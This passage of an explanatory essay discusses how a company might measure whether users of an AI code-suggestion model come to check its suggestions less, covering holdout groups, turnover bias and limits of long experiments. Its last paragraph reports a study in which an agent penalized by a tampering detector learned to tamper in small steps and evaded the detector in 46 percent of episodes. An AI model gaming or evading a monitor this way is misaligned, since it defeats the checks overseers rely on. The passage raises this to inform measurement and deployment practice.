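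The company could account for much of this by keeping another random group on the old model the whole time and comparing how often that group and the probe group accept the old model's suggestions on the same day. In the example, once users have settled, the group kept on the old model would accept 31 percent and the probe group 35 percent. Google's long-term ad experiments used the same kind of comparison because Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to adjust for shifts in a change's immediate effect through modeling. They also compared the groups before the experiment to check that they were alike.

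Even a clear difference between the groups might reflect warranted trust. If the current model is excellent, its users have good reason to accept more suggestions, and they can't tell when one came from the old version. Tracking the old version's flawed suggestions separately would help distinguish warranted trust from reduced checking.

Turnover is another possible explanation. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, also from Microsoft, warns of survivorship bias, which here would mean that the people who rejected the most suggestions had left. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing (2026)* warns that averages over active users can mislead when participation changes. The company would need to record who left each group and compare people who had accepted similar shares of suggestions at the start.

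The probe could also miss a real change. People who trust a tool more may use it for harder code, where the old model does worse. Li similarly notes that tests of a new model can fail to show an improvement because users have learned not to ask for things the previous model did badly. Users who are used to long completions might also reject the old model's short ones out of annoyance, even if they had become less careful in general.

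Published experiments fall well short of such a probe. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical experiments last between three days and three months, and that at least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Longer comparisons are expensive, so platforms usually reserve them for the most important changes. Many platforms also keep updating the product during the test. A model like Tab would also be updated during the probe, so the probe would measure the combined effect of hundreds of versions.

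*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for metrics and datasets that track how people change as they use language models. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends baselines and repeated assessments, and argues that knowing whether someone accepted advice is not enough to judge their agency. Researchers should also check whether the person understood the advice and could have declined it.

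A company that built such a probe would have to avoid using it in training, because a suggestion model penalized for a rise in the probe's reading could learn to change users in ways the probe doesn't measure. In the apple-collecting experiment, Uesato and colleagues penalized one agent whenever a detector caught it tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, rather than to train it.
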